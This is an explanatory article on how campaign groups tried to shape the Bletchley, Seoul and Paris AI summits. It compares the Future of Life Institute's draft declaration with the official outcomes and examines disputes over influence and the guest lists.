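# Civil-society safety advocacy around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

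## The three summits and the groups that tried to influence them

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the next in Seoul in May 2024, and France followed in Paris in February 2025. Civil-society groups tried to influence all three, although none of them had a vote. Civil society here means organisations outside government and business: charities, campaign groups, trade unions, think tanks and, in the summits' own lists, universities. Some of these groups feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while others wanted governments to deal with the damage that AI was already doing to workers and citizens.

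### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a British AI summit to April 2018, when a House of Lords committee proposed a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the real risks of the technology were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligent machines, and for the next few years British policy dealt mostly with bias, opaque decisions and jobs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, worry about more capable systems spread through government, and the summit Britain eventually held had a different subject from the one the committee had proposed.

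The Bletchley summit, officially the AI Safety Summit, dealt with "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the time. About 150 people attended on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, according to the text the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release, and Britain presented its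 AI Safety Institute, a public body that would do such testing.

The Seoul summit was smaller and partly online. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 and ministers met in person the next day, with the same invitation list as at Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The hosts added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety as official themes. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministers' statement. China signed neither. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. The result that mattered most to campaigners was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies about how they would handle severe risks in their models.

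France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and made it far larger than the previous two. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. India co-chaired the summit. The Prime Minister of Canada published a version of the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, though CSIS counts 61. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

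| Official title | Date and place | Host | Countries | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 28 and the EU | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, Seoul and online | South Korea and United Kingdom | 27 and the EU signed the ministers' statement | Seoul Declaration; safety commitments by companies |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Over 100 took part; 58 signed | Paris statement |

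India hosted another summit in 2026 and handed the hosting role to Switzerland, as the news agency ANI reported in *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss government has scheduled the Geneva summit for 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

### How a summit works

The AI summit series has no founding treaty or permanent office. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from just before the Paris summit, contrast it with the annual UN climate conferences. For those, states first agreed a convention, which set up a secretariat to organise the meetings. The AI summits instead began with one government deciding to hold a meeting and another offering to hold the next. The host therefore chooses the topics and the guests, and nobody outside government has a right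 to attend.

Britain used that freedom to keep Bletchley narrow. The UK government's introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined AI safety broadly, as preventing many types of harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm. But it limited the summit mainly to misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international forums and to each country's own policy. The government planned for around 100 participants, and for the second day the Prime Minister convened only "a small group of governments, companies and experts", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme*.

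France had the same freedom but made the opposite choice. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: how AI could serve the public, what it would mean for jobs, its place in innovation and culture, how to make it trustworthy, and how countries should govern it together. A steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions advised on the programme, but France chose its members. Switzerland is preparing the Geneva summit in much the same way. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has already set the summit's strategic direction and set aside nearly six million francs to organise it.

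The declaration is the one part of a summit that the host cannot produce alone, because other governments have to sign it. It sets out shared views and intentions but creates no legal duties. EU officials classed the Paris text as a "non-binding instrument", and their paperwork gives a rare view of how such a text is drafted. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The British published the Bletchley declaration on the first of the summit's two days, so negotiators there too must have settled the wording before most of the discussion took place.

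Under this timetable, it is too late to change the wording by the time ministers arrive. Campaigners who want a change have to find a sympathetic government weeks earlier, without seeing the official draft unless somebody leaks it.

The wording also leaves governments a lot of discretion. At Bletchley they resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act", and they "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities. There is no penalty for doing nothing. Such texts still have some value. Velasco and colleagues argue that regular meetings put pressure on governments and companies to have something to present, and they point out that companies at Seoul promised to bring their risk policies to Paris. Because that promise was public and had a date, outsiders could hold the companies to it.

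### What an outside group can do

Before a summit, groups can submit briefings, lists of demands or even complete draft declarations, some of them at the host's invitation. The UK government's summary of engagement before the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions 24 events with hundreds of participants, who spoke about deepfakes, bias and jobs as well as frontier risks. But ministers had published the summit's five objectives before these events began, and the scope did not change. The summary also attributes its points to "some participants" or "event attendees", never to a named organisation, which makes credit hard to assign. If a charity proposed a phrase in September and governments adopted it in November, the phrase may have come from the charity, from a ministry that had the same idea, or from a company.

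France consulted on a larger scale. Over 800 people took part in working groups that met from the summer of 2024. A separate exercise gathered views from more than 11,000 citizens and over 200 expert organisations, according to an April survey of civil-society priorities by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025). These figures don't show what the organisers did with the responses.

The memo by Velasco and colleagues is itself a submission of this sort, and an instructive one. Its long list of authors includes Charles Martinet of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Academics and staff of Google DeepMind signed it too. The memo recommends a core track on advanced AI for the leading countries and the leading AI companies, and a second, wider track on AI in the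 public interest. The plan would have kept the summits on the subject that CeSIA and the Future of Life Institute care about most. It would also have given companies a defined place in the central discussion, perhaps as observers, and campaigners none. (The memo carries a note that not every author agrees with every recommendation.)

A group can also try to win an invitation. *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* is an account by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open copyright licences, which was an official participant in Paris. Participants get access to ministers and officials for a day or two, after the declaration is finished. Because invitations depend on the host's goodwill, guests may be more careful about what they say. Groups that the government left out of Bletchley complained about the guest list, and shortly before Paris, Renaissance Numérique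 (2025) was still asking organisers to select civil-society participants more openly and transparently.

Groups without a seat at a summit can criticise it through open letters and the press, or meet alongside it. In London, the AI Fringe brought together charities, academics and companies in what its organisers described as "a separate event". The Paris summit had about 100 side events over some ten days, and CSIS had the impression that everyone except industry and investors was attending a different summit. Fringe events let people discuss what the host has left out, but there is no guarantee that anyone from the official meeting will listen.

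Groups can also protest. PauseAI, a volunteer network that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, organized demonstrations around the summits. Protesters don't need permission to attend, and they give journalists covering a summit something to film, but protest is poorly suited to getting a particular clause into a text.

Outside groups can also work between summits. Velasco and colleagues write that one job of a secretariat would be to track commitments between meetings. The summits have no secretariat, but an outside group can do part of this job by comparing what companies and governments publish with what they promised. It doesn't need an invitation, but the promises must be precise enough to check, and the Seoul commitments came closest to that.

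### Catastrophic risks and present harms

The groups that tried to influence the summits fall into two broad camps. Catastrophic-risk groups are mainly concerned with large-scale misuse of advanced AI or loss of human control over it. They include the Future of Life Institute, CeSIA, PauseAI and SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Present-harm groups are mainly concerned with how AI already affects workers, rights and public services. They include the TUC, the federation of British trade unions; Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online; and the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies.

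The two camps disagree less about what governments should do than their quarrels suggest. Both want binding rules instead of voluntary promises, and both want someone other than the developer to test AI systems, but for different reasons. A catastrophic-risk group does not trust a company to judge whether its own model could help someone build a biological weapon, while a trade union does not trust the seller of recruitment software to report that its product discriminates. The British chair recorded that several participants at Bletchley also expected voluntary commitments to need a legal basis eventually. Renaissance Numérique, drawing on the French consultation, lists risk thresholds and holding companies accountable for their commitments among the main concerns, and people from either camp could support both.

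The groups disagree about which harms should come first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the central complaint against AI safety work as the "distraction argument", which holds that focusing on unlikely but enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalised people. Safety researchers, in turn, question whether the remedies that ethics researchers propose are workable. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two fields' papers and finds that fairness, algorithmic bias, labour and the environment are prominent in AI ethics, while talk of catastrophic risk occurs only in the AI safety papers. Both works study researchers rather than campaign groups, which also answer to members and funders, but the summit campaigns divided along much the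 same line.

A catastrophic-risk group could answer that governments can do both, as participants at Bletchley did according to the British chair's summary. The argument is logically hard to fault, but a summit lasts two days and has a limited number of seats. When Britain chose misuse and loss of control as its subjects, catastrophic-risk groups could argue about how to carry out the agenda, while a trade union first had to argue that its concerns belonged on it. In Paris, work had its own theme, and catastrophic-risk groups had to argue for a place on the agenda.

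*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should draw no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, and several organisations around the summits would be hard to place on either side of one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that helped to edit the AI Fringe's report, works on both AI in public services and rules for the most capable models. The Future Society, a non-profit that specialises in AI governance, ran the expert half of the French consultation. According to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the experts came from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. During the consultation, the group collected other people's demands on behalf of the host's summit while it also had its own views on what the summit should do.

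## The Future of Life Institute's proposed declaration for Bletchley Park

Seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a complete draft, addressed to the British hosts, of the declaration it wanted governments to sign. The draft can be compared directly with the text that countries endorsed, which is rarely possible with lobbying. Governments accepted FLI's general statements about risk, adopted weaker versions of about half of its points, and left out the measures that would have restricted AI companies most. It is harder to tell whether the draft influenced the final text, because Britain had chosen the summit's subject before FLI published it.

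### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with a letter from Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan. The brief mentions FLI's open letter from that March, which called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments, but it does not ask the summit for a pause. Tegmark and Aguirre wanted the summit to produce a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, recognition that they concerned all of humanity, and acceptance that governments had to intervene urgently, with "hard law where appropriate".

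The draft declaration has three statements of principle and five agreements. One agreement is a promise to write national AI safety strategies, and it contains seven measures, including mandatory audits. Before releasing a potentially dangerous model, a company would have to let an independent third party examine it for dangerous capabilities and check whether people could control it. FLI's roadmap for the period after the summit adds that a company could not release a model that failed the audit.

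FLI also proposed monitoring large computing clusters, the data centres where companies train their models. It considered this hardware the best place for governments to intervene, because the most capable models need several thousand advanced chips and a building full of chips is easier to find and inspect than software. Governments would first map the clusters and their supply chains, then make developers report large training runs, and eventually require a licence for such runs.

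FLI also wanted limits on open release, where a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and change. Training a powerful model is expensive, but consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a trained one for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens. The limits would apply above a set level of capability, so developers could still publish weaker models.

The proposed declaration called for countries to meet every six months and for a working group to draw up a blueprint for a global agency that would coordinate the governance of advanced AI, advise on safety standards and "ensure global adherence". FLI wanted the blueprint ready for the next summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024, and wanted Britain to act as secretariat until the agency could operate independently.

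The brief also recommended that Britain invite China to the summit, keep autonomous weapons off the agenda because a separate treaty process existed, and balance companies' views with those of academics and civil society. FLI proposed a session on harm that simple algorithms had already done, with speakers on Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both cases, the authorities wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people.

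### The draft beside the official texts

The table below compares FLI's fifteen points with what governments agreed. It draws on three documents that the UK government published: the declaration, the chair's summary and *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from a session on the second day between ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies. "Weaker" means that governments accepted the aim but made it voluntary, vaguer or narrower. Ideas that participants discussed but did not agree on count as absent.

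| FLI's draft | Official texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI could have catastrophic consequences; reducing the risk must be a global priority | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; better understanding of the risks is "especially urgent" | Adopted |
| The public sector must lead and regulate advanced AI carefully | Countries should "consider" the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Weaker |
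| Risks cross borders and need intensive global coordination | Many risks are "inherently international"; countries will "intensify and sustain" cooperation | Adopted |
| A summit every six months | South Korea within six months, France after a year, no schedule beyond that | Weaker |
| More public funding for safety research | Governments plan to invest, "depending on their circumstances" | Weaker |
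| National AI safety strategies | "Risk-based policies" that may differ from country to country | Weaker |
| Standards and thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Evaluation metrics and testing tools, shared standards "in due course", no thresholds | Weaker |
| Mandatory independent audits before deployment | Voluntary state-led testing before and after deployment | Weaker |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Nothing | Absent |
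| Protocols to stop anyone developing, deploying or stealing dangerous systems | Encouragement to developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities | Weaker |
| Limits on open release of powerful models | A debate without a conclusion | Absent |
| Immediate improvement of cybersecurity at AI companies | Cybersecurity appears only as an area of risk | Absent |
| Liability law adapted to AI | Nothing | Absent |
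| A working group to design a global agency | Cooperation through "existing international fora" | Absent |
| Companies share information with the UK taskforce, which also serves other countries | Companies will work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which will partner with other countries | Adopted |

The three points that governments adopted required little of them. Two are statements of belief. The third concerns the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and the leading companies had promised months earlier to cooperate with the taskforce.

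Testing is the most important of the weakened points. FLI wanted a legal duty with the power to block a release. The Bletchley agreement on testing was voluntary, and companies could withdraw without penalty. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, acknowledged a week later that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Still, no such arrangement between states and developers had existed before 2023. Clifford also gave a good reason for governments to do the testing: companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them.

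Some of what the declaration lacks came up in the discussions. The chair's summary lists "more ambitious policies" for later summits, including a presumption that a model is dangerous until proven safe, with "gates" it must pass before deployment, and government testing of models while companies are still training them. Both are close to FLI's roadmap, but the summary doesn't name who proposed them.

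Governments disagreed on open release, which Clifford put first among the big questions the summit left unanswered. Supporters told the organisers that openness lets outsiders inspect powerful systems and keeps a few American companies from controlling them. Opponents replied that nobody can take back a published model. Governments chose to work through existing bodies rather than the proposed global agency, and their declaration uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times.

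### The companies' safety policies

FLI also asked that companies wanting to attend submit their safety plans in advance, and that Britain share the plans with other governments for scrutiny. Of FLI's requests to the hosts, this came closest to being met in full. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Donelan asked for such policies in September, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October. Inflection AI followed. The policies were public, whereas FLI had asked only for them to be shared with governments.

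*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the UK government asked about, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), labels for AI-generated material and controls on training data. The area nearest to FLI's concerns was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets out beforehand which risks it will monitor and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. Officials published 42 recommended practices alongside the policies, but stressed that companies did not have to follow them.

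Within days, a group of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, checked the policies against those practices. Their paper, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Anthropic scored 82% of the maximum, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. The scores measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they did.

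People who feared human extinction from AI were not satisfied either. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that danger, thought none of the companies' policies were "close to adequate". In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), Soares called most of the government's questions "fine asks" but found independent risk assessments and limits on computing power missing. Matthew Gray, who read the policies more closely for the same review, added that such documents offered little to evaluate unless a company openly resisted the questions or gave a foolish answer.

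FLI was probably asking for something the government and companies were already inclined to do. Donelan requested the policies in the same month as FLI's brief, so the brief could have influenced her, but the government had already announced on 4 September that the summit would consider "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take". Companies were also acting on their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first voluntary policies of this kind to September 2023.

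### FLI's scorecard

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) three days after the companies published their voluntary policies and two days before Britain opened the summit. The scorecard compares the main proposals for governing AI and divides them into those with binding safety standards and those without. FLI argued that competition was too strong for companies to keep to voluntary guidelines, and it counted the British taskforce's approach among the voluntary ones.

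FLI published its own alternative with the scorecard. Like Anthropic's scaling policy, it sorts AI systems into four safety levels, with stricter requirements at each level. But while Anthropic's policy lets development continue as long as the company considers it safe, FLI's would require developers to convince government-appointed experts before training or deploying a system, much as drug makers must convince a medicines regulator. The more advanced systems would need a built-in off-switch for the authorities, and those at the highest level would need approval from the UN Security Council until an international agency existed.

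FLI also revived its call for a pause, which it had left out of its September requests. It wanted an immediate halt for every system that did not meet its standards, but said people could continue to enjoy the AI products they already used. The scorecard has an obvious weakness as an assessment because FLI chose the criteria and included its own proposal in the comparison. It is more useful as evidence of what FLI wanted on the eve of the summit. The Bletchley outcome contained no binding rules and fell far short of what FLI wanted.

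### Who shaped the agenda

The resemblance between FLI's draft and the declaration is weak evidence that FLI influenced it. The UK government published its five objectives for the summit on 4 September, six days before the date on FLI's brief. The first two were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and "the need for action", and a process for international collaboration. Two of FLI's three aims were therefore already official policy, and Tegmark and Aguirre wrote that they imagined preparations were "well under way". Their remaining aim, urgent government intervention including binding law, had no counterpart among the objectives. If the brief had changed the government's mind, the change ought to be visible there, but the summit did not meet that aim.

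The brief came too late to be the origin of the agenda, but FLI could still have influenced it earlier. The government based its objectives on earlier consultation, and Donelan had met a "cross-section of civil society groups" the week before announcing them. FLI's open letter had been circulating since March. PauseAI also claims to have helped bring about the summit.

The best evidence from people close to the decision points to Sunak and the heads of the AI companies. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak received the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that after polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks, invited them to the planned summit and obtained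 a promise of early access to their models. Sunak supposedly also asked why they had signed a statement comparing the danger of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but that statement only came out on 30 May. Either Sunak knew of it in advance or the sources mixed up two conversations.

*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reports that hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement and that Sunak announced the summit soon afterwards. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the focus on safety came from the Prime Minister, who believed that summer that models were already surprising their makers and that companies were about to release successors that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Clifford was not a neutral witness, since crediting the Prime Minister was part of the job. None of this evidence mentions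 FLI.

Three of the closest matches between the brief and the outcome also have other explanations. FLI proposed calling the consequences "potentially catastrophic", and the declaration uses the word "catastrophic". But Sunak was personally pressing other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm" two weeks before the summit, as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). FLI suggested May 2024 for the next summit, and the Seoul summit took place that month. Clifford, however, called the six-month interval "a bit of a coup" and attributed it to the worry that AI would outrun a slower process. FLI recommended Yoshua Bengio as a speaker, and he went on to lead the scientific report. But Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology, told the same committee that the government got to know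 Bengio through the taskforce's advisory board.

FLI was on the guest list at Bletchley, so it could also make its case in person. On its *AI Safety Summits* page, FLI describes its role as advice and support and praises the summits for producing the international scientific report, but does not claim credit for any clause of the declaration. It sent recommendations again before the summits in Paris and New Delhi.

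### The dispute over influence

Critics focused more on the people around the Prime Minister than on FLI's draft. The Citizens, a British group of journalists and campaigners, published a long critique in October 2023. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* blames the summit's focus on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and some of its largest donors fund work on the risk of human extinction from AI.

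The Citizens examined members of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which it said was driving the summit's agenda. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. The researcher David Krueger had received more than $2 million from funders linked to the movement. Clifford's investment company had taken money from two founders of DeepMind, and Bengio's research institute had received about $10 million from Google over several years. The Citizens argued that large AI companies gain from talk of a distant apocalypse because it distracts from the harm they do now and because new rules would keep out smaller rivals.

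These connections are a good reason to ask how the government chose its advisers. They don't show that any adviser changed the agenda, and The Citizens phrased most of its conclusions as questions. The argument about rivals also doesn't fit the outcome well, since the summit produced no rules that could keep anyone out. The argument about attention fits better, because a company could benefit from a summit about future dangers whether or not it led to regulation.

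The same accusation came from other political directions. The British magazine spiked, which is hostile to regulation, declared in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" with money from Silicon Valley billionaires. The AI Now Institute complained in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that in 2023 fears about human survival "often eclipsed" the harms of corporate control over AI and distracted governments from enforcing existing laws. Even Gill, a sympathetic observer, noted criticism of the "narrow cast list" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, while giving Sunak credit for trying to lead.

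Replying for the government, Mian told MPs that the division between civil-society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold". The published guest list didn't fit that division. Clifford added that one presentation at the summit had dealt with bias, describing a model that offered less ambitious career advice to users who gave signs of being working class. Both men were defending their own work, but they conceded part of the critics' case. Clifford said the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and Mian said the government had relied on "quite a small set of organisations" for technical expertise.

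FLI's brief is stronger evidence against the accusation that the catastrophic-risk groups were serving the industry. The groups wanted compulsory audits, licences for large training runs and legal liability, all of which would have fallen most heavily on the biggest developers. They still had personal ties to the industry. FLI's list of recommended experts includes Christiano, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection AI. But where the groups and the companies disagreed, the companies mostly got their way. TIME reports that British officials asked the leading developers for their model weights in the summer of 2023. The developers flatly refused, and the officials gave up, partly because they needed the companies' goodwill.

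People who worried about extinction therefore seem to have had considerable influence over the summit's subject, mostly through scientists, executives and advisers with access to Downing Street, but very little over what governments agreed to do about the risk. The critics' complaint about priorities still stands, because FLI's failure to get binding rules did not help groups that had to fight for a place on the agenda.

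The argument over funding has continued. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of funding alarm about AI. Open Philanthropy replied in Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that politicians of all parties recognise, and that it also values AI's potential benefits for science and growth. This reply doesn't settle whether its grants gave one set of worries an advantage. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated decisions affect people, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to the "outsized resources" behind the schools of thought that promote concern about them.

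## Complaints of exclusion at Bletchley Park and Seoul

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". They complained about whom the government had invited and which risks it planned to discuss. The official guest list supports only part of the first complaint, since it includes several outspoken critics of the AI industry but no trade union. The second complaint is harder to dispute, because the government had deliberately narrowed the subject. In May 2024, six South Korean organisations protested similarly about the Seoul summit. The official guest list for Seoul is much shorter and includes no Korean campaign group.

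### The open letter of October 2023

The TUC and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, a British campaign for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the TUC published the full text. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International signed it, as did British unions including Unite, Unison and Prospect. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also lists three large union federations: the American AFL-CIO, with 12.5 million workers, the European Trade Union Confederation, with 45 million, and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million. The coordinators first described the signatories as "organisations, experts and campaigners", but a few lines later as more than 100 civil society organisations, a slight overstatement that Computer Weekly repeated.

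The signatories wrote that the government had involved civil society in the summit in a "selective and limited" way and had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They wanted these people to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people deciding the future of AI.

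Critics called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They listed harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, being treated unfairly when seeking a loan because of a postcode, or living under biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They argued that addressing these harms would also lay the foundations for managing future risks. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the group's Abby Burke added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale".

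The two complaints are separate, since Britain could have invited trade unions to discuss biological weapons, or AI companies to discuss biased recruitment software. The signatories treated them as one problem because they suspected that companies had steered the agenda away from the harm their products were doing. But the government announced its focus on frontier AI in early September, before it settled the guest list, and then used that focus to decide whom to invite. The signatories could reply that the heads of three AI companies had already met Sunak in May.

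The unions had reason to expect to be left out. Baroness O'Grady, a Labour peer and former head of the TUC, had asked the government whether the summit would deal with hiring, firing and surveillance at work, and whether it planned to invite a TUC representative. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible, confirmed on 26 October that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights" (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He thanked union representatives for their analysis and said he looked forward to hearing more from them after the summit, but did not answer the question about an invitation. Paddy Lillis, general secretary of the shopworkers' union Usdaw (2023), said it was no surprise that a Conservative Prime Minister would not engage with unions, although by Camrose's account ministers had engaged with them outside the summit.

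### Counting the guest list

The signatories could not check their complaint against the guest list, because the UK government seems not to have published it until a day later. The government's introductory page for the summit is dated 31 October, and its last recorded change is the addition of the attendees.

The list, also from the UK government, has 120 entries: 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". The table below sorts those 46 by type of organisation. Schools and institutes that belong to a university count as universities, and organisations that mainly give out money count as funders. Groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk or mainly on present harms go under those headings, even if much of their work is research. The remaining academies, think tanks and institutes count as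 research bodies, including those that work on both kinds of risk, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

| Type | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | Berkeley; Birmingham; Columbia; Córdoba; Cork; ETH AI Center; Harvard's Berkman Center; Liverpool John Moores; Montréal; Oxford, its Blavatnik School and its Internet Institute; Singapore; Southern California; Stanford and its Cyber Policy Institute; Virginia |
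| Research bodies | 15 | Ada Lovelace Institute; Alan Turing Institute; British Academy; Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Cohere for AI; Collective Intelligence Project; Institute for Advanced Study; Mila; Partnership on AI; RAND; Responsible AI UK; Royal Society; Technology Innovation Institute |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | 6 | Alignment Research Center; Centre for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute |
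| Present-harm groups | 5 | AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Centre for Democracy and Technology; Mozilla Foundation; Real ML |
| Funders | 2 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Open Philanthropy |
| Intergovernmental body | 1 | African Commission on Human and People's Rights |
| Trade unions | 0 | None |

The letter was right on this point, because the list contains no trade union, however its entries are sorted. It also contains no consumer association and no organisation of benefit claimants, migrants or tenants, the people whom automated decisions most often affect. The technology industry had its trade association, techUK, there as well as individual companies.

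The complaint was less accurate about critics. Burke accused the government of excluding "critical expert and activist voices", but its list included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Both are among the industry's best-known opponents, and the AI Now Institute, like Mozilla, had signed the open letter. The list has six catastrophic-risk groups and five present-harm groups, though a few debatable classifications could shift the balance in either direction. Open Philanthropy could be counted as a catastrophic-risk group, as could Apollo Research and Conjecture, which both work on keeping advanced AI under control but which the government listed among the companies. Counting the Ada Lovelace Institute and Responsible AI UK as present-harm groups would bring that side to seven.

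The larger imbalance is between researchers and everyone else. Universities and research bodies make up 32 of the 46 entries under "academia and civil society", and the University of Oxford has three. Only six of the 46 are based outside Europe and North America. One of the funders, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British state agency then chaired by Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for Sunak. About a dozen independent campaigning organisations attended, fewer than a reader might assume from the 46 names.

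The count has limits because the list gives only the names of organisations, not how many people each one sent, who they were, who spoke, or who stayed for the smaller meetings on the second day. People at the same university can also disagree about AI. Berkeley employs both Stuart Russell, who warned before the summit that AI could wipe out humanity, and Deborah Raji, who wanted governments to deal with present harms first. The list also doesn't show whom the government invited. When an MP asked ministers in November to publish both the invitation and attendance lists, the UK government pointed to the published list of organisations that had attended and did not address the request for the invitation list. A union could have been invited and declined, although the TUC's public anger makes that very unlikely.

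### The government's defence

The government defended the guest list mainly by citing limited space. Clifford wrote on social media that Bletchley Park was a small venue and the summit needed a tight focus, so about 100 people could attend. "This means making very tough decisions about invitations!" he wrote, as quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*. Places would be split roughly equally among ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and civil society, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Only companies building the most powerful models would qualify.

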